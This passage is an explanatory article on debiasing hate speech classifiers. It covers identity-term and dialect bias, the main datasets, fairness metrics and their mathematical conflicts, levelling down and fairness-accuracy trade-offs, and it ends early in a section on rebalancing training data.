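# Debiasing hate speech classifiers: methods and their costs in accuracy

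## Why hate speech classifiers flag some groups' harmless text more often

A toxicity classifier scores text for rude, abusive or hateful content. Hate speech classifiers look specifically for attacks on people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or a similar attribute. Online platforms use them because human moderators cannot read everything. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) counted 63 million comments on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia alone.

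These classifiers often give high scores to harmless text that mentions a minority group or whose author writes in a minority dialect. Such errors affect the people that rules against hate speech are meant to protect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, cite an early case in which Google's Perspective API, a public scoring service, gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used the same service to compare two versions of one sentence. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while its equivalent in African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 95%.

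Debiasing means trying to remove this error. A debiased classifier may miss more abuse, lose accuracy overall, or produce scores that no longer match how often text is toxic. How much of this apparent loss is real depends partly on where the bias came from.

### Text about a group and text by a group

Identity term bias means that merely mentioning a group raises a text's toxicity score, as in "I am a gay man." Dialect bias means that markers of a dialect raise the score, as in "I saw his ass yesterday," which mentions no group. Researchers have studied dialect bias mostly for African American English (AAE).

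Identity term bias depends on which groups a text mentions rather than who wrote it, so it affects a straight columnist who writes about same-sex marriage but not a gay man who writes about football. A remedy that works on a list of identity words will therefore do little for a speaker of AAE who never uses them. To measure either identity term bias or dialect bias, researchers test the classifier separately on a subgroup, which is the set of texts that mention a given identity or use a given dialect. For identity term bias, they compare its performance on the subgroup with its performance on the background, which is all the other texts.

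### How a text classifier works

Building a classifier starts with labelled examples. Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack, and collected about ten answers for each comment. An encoder then turns each text into a vector of numbers, called its representation. Wulczyn and colleagues used an encoder that counted words or short runs of characters, and Sap and colleagues used a neural network that processes the words in sequence.

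An output layer converts the representation into a probability for each class, and the probability of the toxic class serves as the score. Training compares it with the label by means of a loss function, usually the cross-entropy:

H(y, ŷ) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here y is the label, ŷ is the prediction, and the sum runs over the classes. If a comment is labeled "toxic" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average loss over all examples. Whoever runs the classifier then picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text.

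This procedure does not take groups into account, so a small group counts only in proportion to its share of the examples. The classifier also learns to predict labels, which are a matter of opinion. Wulczyn and colleagues tried training on either the majority verdict of ten annotators or the fraction who saw an attack. Classifiers trained on the fractions ranked comments better, even when the test was to predict the majority verdict.

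### The datasets

Five collections recur throughout the research on debiasing.

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Source of group information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Talk | 115,737 comments | Personal attack or not | None supplied; researchers search for identity words |
| Civil Comments | 1.8 million comments | Degree of toxicity | Raters marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 comments |
| Davidson | 24,802 tweets | Hate speech, offensive, neither | None supplied; researchers apply a dialect detector |
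| Founta | 80,000 tweets, about 100,000 in a later release | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal | None supplied; researchers apply a dialect detector |
| Blodgett dialect corpus | 59.2 million tweets | No toxicity labels | Dialect estimated from census data and wording |

Abuse is rare, so a random sample contains very little of it. In the random part of Wikipedia Talk, only 0.9% of comments were attacks. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, about 17% of which were attacks. For the Davidson dataset, described in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) kept only tweets that contained a term from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech. Annotators judged 5% of these tweets hateful and 76% offensive but not hateful, which leaves relatively few examples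 of ordinary speech.

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, drew 70,000 of their tweets at random and added 10,000 with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet. Across the whole workforce, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, which made it an unusual group for judging American slang.

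*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced Civil Comments, a dataset from online comment forums, to measure identity term bias.

### Where group labels come from, and how they err

The most direct way to identify which groups a comment mentions is to ask people. Borkan and colleagues asked raters questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", with answers chosen from a fixed list. Raters catch phrases like "people who do not believe in any god", which a search for the word "atheist" would miss. But the list leaves out many groups, and the labelled comments are not a random sample, because a model picked some of them as likely to mention an identity.

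An author's dialect is hard to identify from a list of words, and Twitter accounts rarely state race, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used location in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took tweets with coordinates in the United States and looked up the census area of each, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the local shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents across tweets. They then fitted a topic model, which statistically explains each text as a mixture of vocabularies, with one vocabulary for each of the four populations. The user's neighbourhood sets the expected mixture, but the words of a tweet can shift it, so a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can be labelled white-aligned. They kept only users whose language was at least 80% from one vocabulary and under 5% from the Hispanic and Asian vocabularies combined,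 which left 830,000 African-American-aligned and 7.3 million white-aligned tweets.

The resulting detector is a rough proxy for race. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) point out in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that some African Americans do not use the dialect, and some people who use it are not African American. Sap and colleagues checked the detector against a survey in which Twitter users reported their own race, and found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE probability and whether its author reported being African American. The detector also depends on word frequencies. If some of the words that identify AAE are swear words, the detector itself creates part of any link between dialect and toxicity.

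Researchers can also train a second classifier to detect the target group, which *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes as the group that a text is "directed at or about". One post may target several groups, so a detector that returns only one will miss the others. The detector, which is used to measure unfairness, can also be unfair itself if its accuracy differs between groups.

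### Three causes

Even if every label is correct, a classifier can learn to give harmless comments higher toxicity scores because they mention a certain group. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality are, according to Borkan and colleagues. People attack gay men and lesbians online, and the data reflect it. If a fraction q of comments with some word is toxic, and the model gives them all a score of p based on that word alone, the average cross-entropy is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. So the best score for a comment that mentions homosexuality, based on that mention alone, is 0.28, compared with 0.08 for comments overall. The 72% of these comments that are harmless get the same higher starting score. Lucas Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that many identity terms were also over-represented among toxic Wikipedia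 comments.

Context often corrects the starting score, but not always. Davidson and colleagues report that their 2017 classifier wrongly flagged a tweet by a gay man who was delighted to see an openly queer actor in a leading role; the words "gay" and "queer" outweighed the rest of the tweet.

Scarce training data is a separate problem. When a group supplies few examples, errors on them barely change the average loss, so training fits the model mostly to other groups' text. This can cause either false alarms or missed abuse. The 2017 classifier did well on anti-Black racism and homophobia, which were common in its data, but missed a tweet demanding the deportation of Chinese people. Scarcity can also arise before anyone collects toxic comments, because developers build language tools mostly from standard written text. Blodgett and colleagues found that 79% of strongly AAE-aligned words were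 missing from a large dictionary, compared with 58% of strongly white-aligned ones.

The Davidson dataset lacks harmless examples of African American English (AAE), even though AAE is over-represented in it. The over-representation arises because some of the Hatebase terms used to collect the dataset are common in AAE.

The third cause is wrong labels. An annotator who does not know a dialect may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. A classifier trained on these labels reproduces the error, and adding more tweets labeled by the same annotators reinforces it. The same annotators usually label the test set too, so a classifier that avoids their error scores lower on the test.

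*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same distinctions under the names lexical, sampling and annotation bias, though it treats lexical bias as a consequence of the other two. The causes do overlap, but separating them is useful in practice because adding harmless examples weakens a misleading word association but doesn't correct a wrong label.

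### The evidence on African American English

Sap and colleagues first used the Blodgett detector to compute the correlation between a tweet's probability of being AAE and each toxicity label. It was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta data. They then removed tweets containing each word of the vocabulary in turn to see whether a single word was responsible. Almost all the correlations persisted. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the variant of the n-word that ends in -a, which many African Americans use casually.

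Next they trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its false positive rate, the share of texts without a given label that receive it anyway. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the Davidson classifier marked 46.3% of the AAE ones as offensive and 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. It missed problematic tweets more often when they were white-aligned, labeling 30.5% of these as normal, compared with 4.2% of problematic AAE tweets.

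Overall accuracy hides this disparity. The Davidson classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Its false positive rate of 46.3% on AAE tweets is compatible with that accuracy only if at most about an eighth of the AAE tweets in the test set are non-offensive. The classifier scores well on AAE largely because it labels nearly all of it offensive.

Both classifiers behaved similarly on new data, giving AAE tweets in the Blodgett corpus more than twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive. On tweets from users who had reported their own race, the Davidson classifier gave African American users' tweets about 1.5 times the probability of being "offensive" that it gave white users' tweets. In a 2019 audit, Davidson and colleagues trained simpler classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial disparities in every one. When they compared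 only tweets that shared a keyword, most gaps shrank and a few reversed, but among tweets containing "b*tch" the Founta classifier still predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for Black-aligned text. Differences in vocabulary therefore seem to explain a good part of the disparity, but not all of it.

The Blodgett corpus has no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. The false positive rates rely on labels that may be wrong. If annotators labeled some harmless AAE tweets offensive, a classifier that flags those tweets is counted as correct, and the actual false positive rate is probably higher than 46.3%.

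In an annotation experiment, Sap and colleagues collected five judgments on each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets under three conditions, with different workers in each. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

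| Condition | Workers | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect shown | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race shown | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of how offensive a text would be to anyone. Only information about race significantly affected their ratings of how offensive it was to them personally.

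So identical words got different labels depending on what the annotator knew about the speaker. It is harder to say how much of the change came from better understanding. Workers in both treatment groups also read in their instructions that certain words are harmless when Black speakers use them, which came close to suggesting the answer. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered so as not to seem prejudiced. They also did not train a classifier on the new labels. The experiment is good evidence that annotators' ignorance of dialect inflates toxicity labels, but only weak evidence of how much.

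### Where one can intervene

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) reviews 83 publications and sorts the methods into twelve classes. It groups the classes by whether the methods work on the text, the sample, the model, or information about the whole process.

Grouping debiasing methods by where they intervene makes it easier to follow a classifier from start to finish. Developers can change the data by rewriting or adding texts, resampling or reweighting them, or correcting labels. They can change the training by penalizing reliance on identity words or by adding an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group while the main model is trained to prevent this. They can also alter the representation so that it no longer reveals the group, which Fillies and colleagues count as a change to the model's optimization.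 Developers can instead leave a finished model alone and change its input, an approach that has no class of its own in that taxonomy. Finally, they can correct the output, for instance by changing how scores are converted into labels.

Fillies and colleagues count six of the twelve classes of methods, including adversarial training and output correction, as needing to know the protected attribute, such as race or religion. When a dialect detector supplies that attribute, its errors carry over into the debiasing. Combining methods also causes problems. In an example from Fillies and colleagues, a developer adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, then replaces every gendered word with a neutral token, which leaves the dataset full of duplicates.

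## What fairness and accuracy mean for a hate speech classifier

Whether a debiasing method works depends on how fairness and accuracy are measured. Researchers use several measures of fairness, and a change that improves one can worsen another. An invented set of 1,000 comments can illustrate this. In it, 200 comments mention a certain identity and the other 800 form the background. Of the identity comments, 30% are toxic, compared with 10% of the background. This gap is similar to the one in Civil Comments between comments about homosexuality and comments overall. The classifier applies the same threshold to all 1,000 comments.

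| | Identity set | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 60 | 80 |
| Harmless comments | 140 | 720 |
| Toxic and flagged | 54 | 64 |
| Harmless and flagged | 28 | 36 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 41% | 12.5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 10% | 20% |
| Precision (share of flagged comments that are toxic) | 65.9% | 64% |

The classifier labels 914 comments correctly, so its accuracy is 91.4%. It has a clear identity term bias, since its FPR is four times as high on comments that mention the identity as on the others. Suppose the platform raises the threshold for comments that mention the identity, so that the classifier flags 42 toxic and 7 harmless ones. The FPR is now 5% in both sets, and accuracy rises to 92.3%, but 18 attacks on the group go unflagged, up from 6.

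Accuracy rises because the classifier stops flagging 33 comments at the new threshold, of which 21 are harmless and 12 are toxic. Accuracy counts a missed toxic comment and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed toxic comment is more than 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm (21 divided by 12), the change does more harm than good.

### Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity

In the formulas below, Y is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, Ŷ is 1 if the classifier flags the comment, and A is 1 if the comment mentions the identity. Demographic parity means that the classifier flags the same share of each set:

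P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The classifier in the example violates demographic parity both before the change, with flag rates of 41% and 12.5%, and after it, with rates of 24.5% and 12.5%. A perfect classifier would violate it too, because it would flag 30% and 10%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes this objection to demographic parity, and adds that a classifier can satisfy it by flagging the right people in one group and the wrong ones in the other. Even with perfect knowledge of the labels, the highest accuracy possible under demographic parity in this example is 96%, and a classifier that reaches it leaves 40 of the 60 attacks on the group unflagged.

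One practical advantage of demographic parity is that its formula does not include the toxicity label Y, so researchers can measure it where labels are suspect or missing, much as Sap and colleagues did with the Blodgett corpus.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, means that FPR and FNR are each the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

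A perfect classifier always satisfies this criterion. In the example, both error rates initially differ between the groups. Raising the threshold for one group equalizes the FPR, but it also raises that group's FNR from 10% to 30%, while the other group's stays at 20%.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, turned equalized odds into a pair of scores for toxicity classifiers. The false positive equality difference adds up, over all identity terms t, how far each term's rate is from the overall rate:

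Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The false negative equality difference does the same for FNR. With the single identity in the example, the false positive difference falls from 12.6 percentage points to zero. The false negative difference stays at 5.7 points, although missed attacks on the group triple. The group went from better protected than average to worse protected, but the metric uses absolute values and so doesn't show the change in direction. The sum also grows with the number of terms, so it is only comparable between studies that use the same list.

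Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that covers only one kind of error:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)

Hardt and colleagues had decisions such as loans in mind, where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying. In moderation, Y = 1 means that the comment is toxic, so the formula equalizes recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches. This protects the targets of abuse, but protecting people who write harmless comments requires equalizing the FPR. The higher threshold equalizes the FPR but fails the formula as written, because recall is 70% for one group and 80% for the other. Readers therefore need to know which error rate is equalized to interpret a claim that a hate speech classifier satisfies "equal opportunity".

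### Counterfactual fairness

All the criteria so far compare averages over different comments. Counterfactual fairness compares a case with an altered version of itself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined it for decisions about people:

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the person's group, X is everything else observed about the person, and U is the unobserved background factors. The expression A←a′ means changing the group to a′ and letting everything that depends on it change too. The prediction should have the same distribution whether or not the group is changed. Leaving the group out of the data is not enough to ensure this. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges a racial group that prefers them, even if its members drive no more aggressively than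 anyone else.

For text there is a simpler version, which Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call counterfactual token fairness. They swap one identity word for another and require the score f to stay within a tolerance ε:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every swapped version x′ of the comment x

The counterfactual token fairness gap is the average of this difference over all swaps. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The differences do not always go against the minority. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, but "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33.

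Some pairs of sentences that differ only in an identity term should score differently. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues argue that such asymmetric pairs are rarer among harmless comments, and they measure the gap in scores separately for those comments. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), training on swapped sentences improved counterfactual fairness on harmless text but worsened it on toxic text. Word swaps cannot test for dialect bias, because a dialect has no single word to swap.

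Counterfactual token fairness and equalized odds can each hold while the other fails. If two identity words appear in different kinds of comment, a classifier may satisfy equalized odds by labeling every real comment correctly, yet mislabel comments made by swapping one word for the other. A classifier that ignores identity words satisfies counterfactual token fairness because it gives a comment and its swapped version the same score, but it may still make more mistakes on the topics that come up with one group.

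Error gaps between groups can change when the wording is held constant. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four large language models on HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, using 421 templates worded identically for seven groups. It compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six on the same templates. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless text) above 0.95. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Differences in false positives largely disappeared once the wording was the same, because they had come from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck contains for only some groups. A gap in false positive rate between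 two sets of real comments may also come from what people write about each group rather than from the identity word.

### Calibration and equal precision

A score is calibrated within groups if it corresponds to the same frequency of toxicity in each of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes this as follows, with S for the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0), for every s

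Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require both sides to equal s, so that 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts comments into bins by score and averages the difference between the share of toxic comments tᵦ and the mean score sᵦ in each bin, weighted by the number of comments nᵦ in the bin out of n in total:

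ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ / n) |tᵦ − sᵦ|

Most comments belong to the background, so a low ECE overall is compatible with a high one in a subgroup.

A classifier can be calibrated and still have identity term bias. If it gave every identity comment in the example a score of 0.3 and every background comment 0.1, it would be perfectly calibrated within groups. But a harmless comment would score three times as high if it mentioned the identity, and hateful and harmless comments in the same group would get the same score.

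Predictive parity, or equal precision, applies the same idea to flags:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0)

The original classifier nearly satisfies predictive parity, with precision of 65.9% in one group and 64% in the other. After the threshold rises, precision in the identity set is 85.7%. Chouldechova points out that even a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in the two groups.

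### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

The example moved from nearly equal precision with unequal FPR to equal FPR with unequal precision. Chouldechova showed that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the white defendants, and this difference makes equal FPR incompatible with equal precision.

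The proof needs only counting. Let p be the base rate, the share of comments that are toxic. Out of N comments the classifier flags p(1 − FNR)N toxic ones and (1 − p)FPR·N harmless ones. Dividing the harmless by the toxic gives (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. Rearranged, this is Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

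If precision and FNR are the same in both groups, the last two factors are too. The first factor is 60/140 in the identity set and 80/720 in the background, so the FPR must be 3.9 times as high in the identity set. If the identity set instead had the background's FPR of 5% and FNR of 20%, the classifier would flag 48 toxic and 7 harmless identity comments. Its precision would then be 87% in the identity set and 64% in the background.

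The result assumes that the base rates differ, that the classifier catches at least some toxic comments, and that it produces some false positives. A classifier that flagged only unmistakable abuse, with no false positives, would have 100% precision for every group and could also have equal FNRs.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They combine calibration within groups with two balance conditions: toxic comments must have the same average score y in both groups, and harmless comments the same average score x. Calibration implies that the scores in each set add up to its number of toxic comments. For the example this gives two equations:

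140x + 60y = 60

720x + 80y = 80

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and have many solutions. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only two exceptions, and an approximate version of the theorem shows that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires coming close to one of them. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, since calibrated scores average 0.3 in one set and 0.1 in the other.

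Neither theorem depends on how the classifier is built, so no debiasing method can avoid them. The conflict is larger for some groups than for others. In Civil Comments, 13.7% of comments that mention women are toxic, about half the share among comments that mention homosexuality. By Chouldechova's equation, equal precision and equal recall would require an FPR about 1.8 times the overall rate for comments that mention women and 4.6 times for those that mention homosexuality. Both theorems also take the labels as given. If annotators wrongly marked harmless comments about a group as toxic, part of the difference in base rates, and therefore part of the conflict, comes from labelling errors.

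Kusner and colleagues suggest predicting only from factors that group membership does not influence. This may be reasonable for decisions about people, but it is hard to apply to hate speech, where the group a comment targets is part of what makes it hateful.

### Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC

FPR and FNR depend on the threshold, and different users of a scoring service choose different thresholds. AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one, does not depend on a threshold. Borkan and colleagues define three versions of AUC, which differ in whether each of the two comments comes from the background (D) or the subgroup (D_g). A + marks toxic comments and a − marks harmless ones.

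| Metric | Comments used | What a low value indicates | Possible range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | D_g⁺ and D_g⁻ | Poor separation of toxic from harmless within the subgroup | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | D⁺ and D_g⁻ | False alarms on the subgroup | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | D⁻ and D_g⁺ | Missed abuse in the subgroup | 0.855 to 0.995 |

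The ranges follow from the original flags, because every flagged comment scores above every unflagged one. BPSN AUC compares 80 × 140 = 11,200 pairs, each with one harmless identity comment and one toxic background comment. The classifier flagged 28 of the harmless comments and missed 16 of the toxic ones, so at least 28 × 16 = 448 pairs, or 4%, are in the wrong order.

Comparing the three AUCs helps to diagnose a problem. On simple test sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version of Google's Perspective toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.00 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It could tell toxic sentences about gay people from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups more often than not.

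Raising the threshold for one group doesn't change these AUCs, because the scores stay the same. Subtracting a constant from every identity comment's score could produce the same flags, but it would raise BPSN AUC and lower BNSP AUC. Borkan and colleagues warn that good threshold-free results do not guarantee good results at every threshold.

AUC also does not detect score shifts too small to put any pair in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares subgroup comments with background comments separately for toxic and harmless comments. For toxic comments, it is ½ minus the probability that a background comment scores above a subgroup comment. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means no consistent shift. In the same test, harmless sentences with the word "queer" had a gap of 0.28 despite a BPSN AUC of 0.99.

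These metrics replaced pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had introduced because AUC within a group can miss bias. If a classifier scores all comments containing some word too high, whether toxic or harmless, AUC within that group can still be excellent. They therefore mixed the group's comments with an equal number from the full dataset and calculated AUC on the mixture.

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: subgroup, background, BPSN and BNSP. Each is weighted by its share of the pairs, which depends on how much of each set is toxic. If the 200 identity comments in the example are mixed with 200 typical background comments, of which 20 are toxic, BPSN pairs make up 11% of the total and BNSP pairs 42%. The false alarms that pinned AUC is supposed to reveal therefore have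 little effect on the score. If half of each set were toxic, each of the four AUCs would have a weight of 25%.

Pinned AUC can change with the proportions of toxic and harmless comments in the test data, even when the model stays the same. In a test of Perspective's first version, deleting half of the harmless sentences that contained "gay" raised the pinned AUC for that word from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the bias had shrunk. The newer AUCs avoid this distortion because each takes all its toxic comments from one set and all its harmless comments from one set.

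### Levelling down

The group criteria require the classifier to treat groups equally, but none of them specifies how well it must treat anyone. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by serving one group worse without helping another. In their example, a cancer screening system misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first improve detection for Black patients as far as they can, then close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients.

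Developers can make a classifier worse for one group while debiasing it, without intending to. They usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness criterion, and the changes that reduce accuracy least are to cases where the classifier is unsure, in both groups. Raising the worse-served group to the other group's level means changing cases where the classifier is more confident, which reduces accuracy more. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the quick-start example of Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, under three fairness criteria, performance rose for one group and fell for the other every time. Standard reports show only the gap between groups, so readers can't see that performance fell for one of them.

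The 1,000 comments show the same pattern. After the threshold change, equalized odds still fails because recall is 70% in the identity set and 80% in the background set. If only these thresholds are available, the most accurate remedy is to lower background recall to 70%. The platform could do this by ignoring the classifier for 2 in 15 background comments, chosen at random, and flagging a random 5% of those. On average, the platform then catches 56 toxic background comments instead of 64, and neither group benefits. Accuracy is 91.5%, still above the original 91.4%. Recall could instead reach about 82% in both sets, but the FPR would be about 14% and accuracy only 85.5%.

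Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum rates instead, such as a recall of at least 80% for every group. The original classifier meets that requirement, but the one with equal FPRs does not. If the requirement is an FPR of at most 10% for every group, only the classifier with equal FPRs meets it. Developers who set such limits still have to decide which error matters more, but they must state how much of each they will accept.

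### The Pareto frontier

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on one of them. The Pareto frontier consists of the classifiers that nothing dominates. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives the formal version, where Acc is accuracy, Dis is a measure of disparity between groups, and F is the set of possible classifiers:

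{(Acc(f), |Dis(f)|) : f in F, and no f′ in F dominates f}

Fairness and accuracy trade off only along the frontier. Below it, a developer can improve fairness without losing accuracy. If disparity means the gap in false positive rates, the higher threshold dominates the original one because it is more accurate and reduces the gap from 15 points to zero. If disparity is measured by missed attacks on the group, neither threshold dominates, because the higher one is more accurate but misses more of these attacks.

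Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, describe what the best possible classifiers look like under demographic parity or equal opportunity. If η is the true probability that a comment is toxic, the most accurate rule is to flag whenever η is at least ½. With a limit δ on the disparity, the best rule uses a different threshold for each group a:

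flag if η ≥ ½ + tₐ(δ)

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends this to many other criteria. For some, including equal precision, the best rule may flag the comments less likely to be toxic instead of the more likely ones. The paper also shows that, when every possible decision rule is considered, including those that use the group, the frontier depends on the population, the goals and the fairness measure, not on the debiasing technique. Real classifiers only estimate η, so they usually fall short of this limit, and a curve traced by one method, or by methods that learn a whole range of trade-offs at once, need not be the true frontier.

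A classifier can be on the frontier without being desirable. *FairPOT* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of frontier in fairness research. One compares accuracy with disparity, while the other compares the groups' own error rates and excludes any classifier that does unnecessary harm to some group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the difference precise by counting a smaller disparity as an advantage alongside lower errors in each group. A levelled-down classifier can be on that fairness-accuracy frontier solely because its groups are equal, but a frontier that considers only the groups' errors excludes it if another classifier serves one group better and none worse.

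### Three costs that share a name

Papers on debiasing often report a single trade-off between fairness and accuracy. That trade-off can mean lower overall accuracy, more missed abuse or less reliable scores, and one can occur without the others.

| | Original | Equal FPR | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91.4% | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Harmless comments flagged | 64 | 43 | 43 |
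| Attacks on the group missed | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Toxic background comments missed | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Precision, identity set | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Precision, background | 64% | 64% | 61% |

Neither correction lowers accuracy, but equal FPR leaves 12 more toxic comments unflagged and equalized odds leaves 20 more, which harms the people those comments attack. The classifier's output also becomes less informative, because a flag, or the lack of one, now indicates a different probability of toxicity in each set. After the threshold change, 12% of unflagged identity comments are toxic, compared with 2% of unflagged background comments. A moderator who relies on the output without knowing this will make worse decisions.

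All three problems can occur together. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compares standard training on Civil Comments with training that gives rare groups more weight. With the added weight, BPSN AUC for comments that mention women rose from 0.880 to 0.940, so false alarms became less likely. But BNSP AUC for these comments fell from 0.954 to 0.852, overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926, and the calibration gaps between identity subgroups and the background widened.

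## Rebalancing and reweighting the training data

One way to reduce identity term bias is to change the examples a classifier learns from. Developers can add examples or give some existing ones more weight in the average loss. Neither approach changes the classifier's design, and most versions need no group information after training.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues made an early attempt at targeted rebalancing, using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted these comments in the same data and found that 57.4% were toxic. With so few harmless uses in its training data, a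 classifier gains little from using the rest of the sentence as well as the word.

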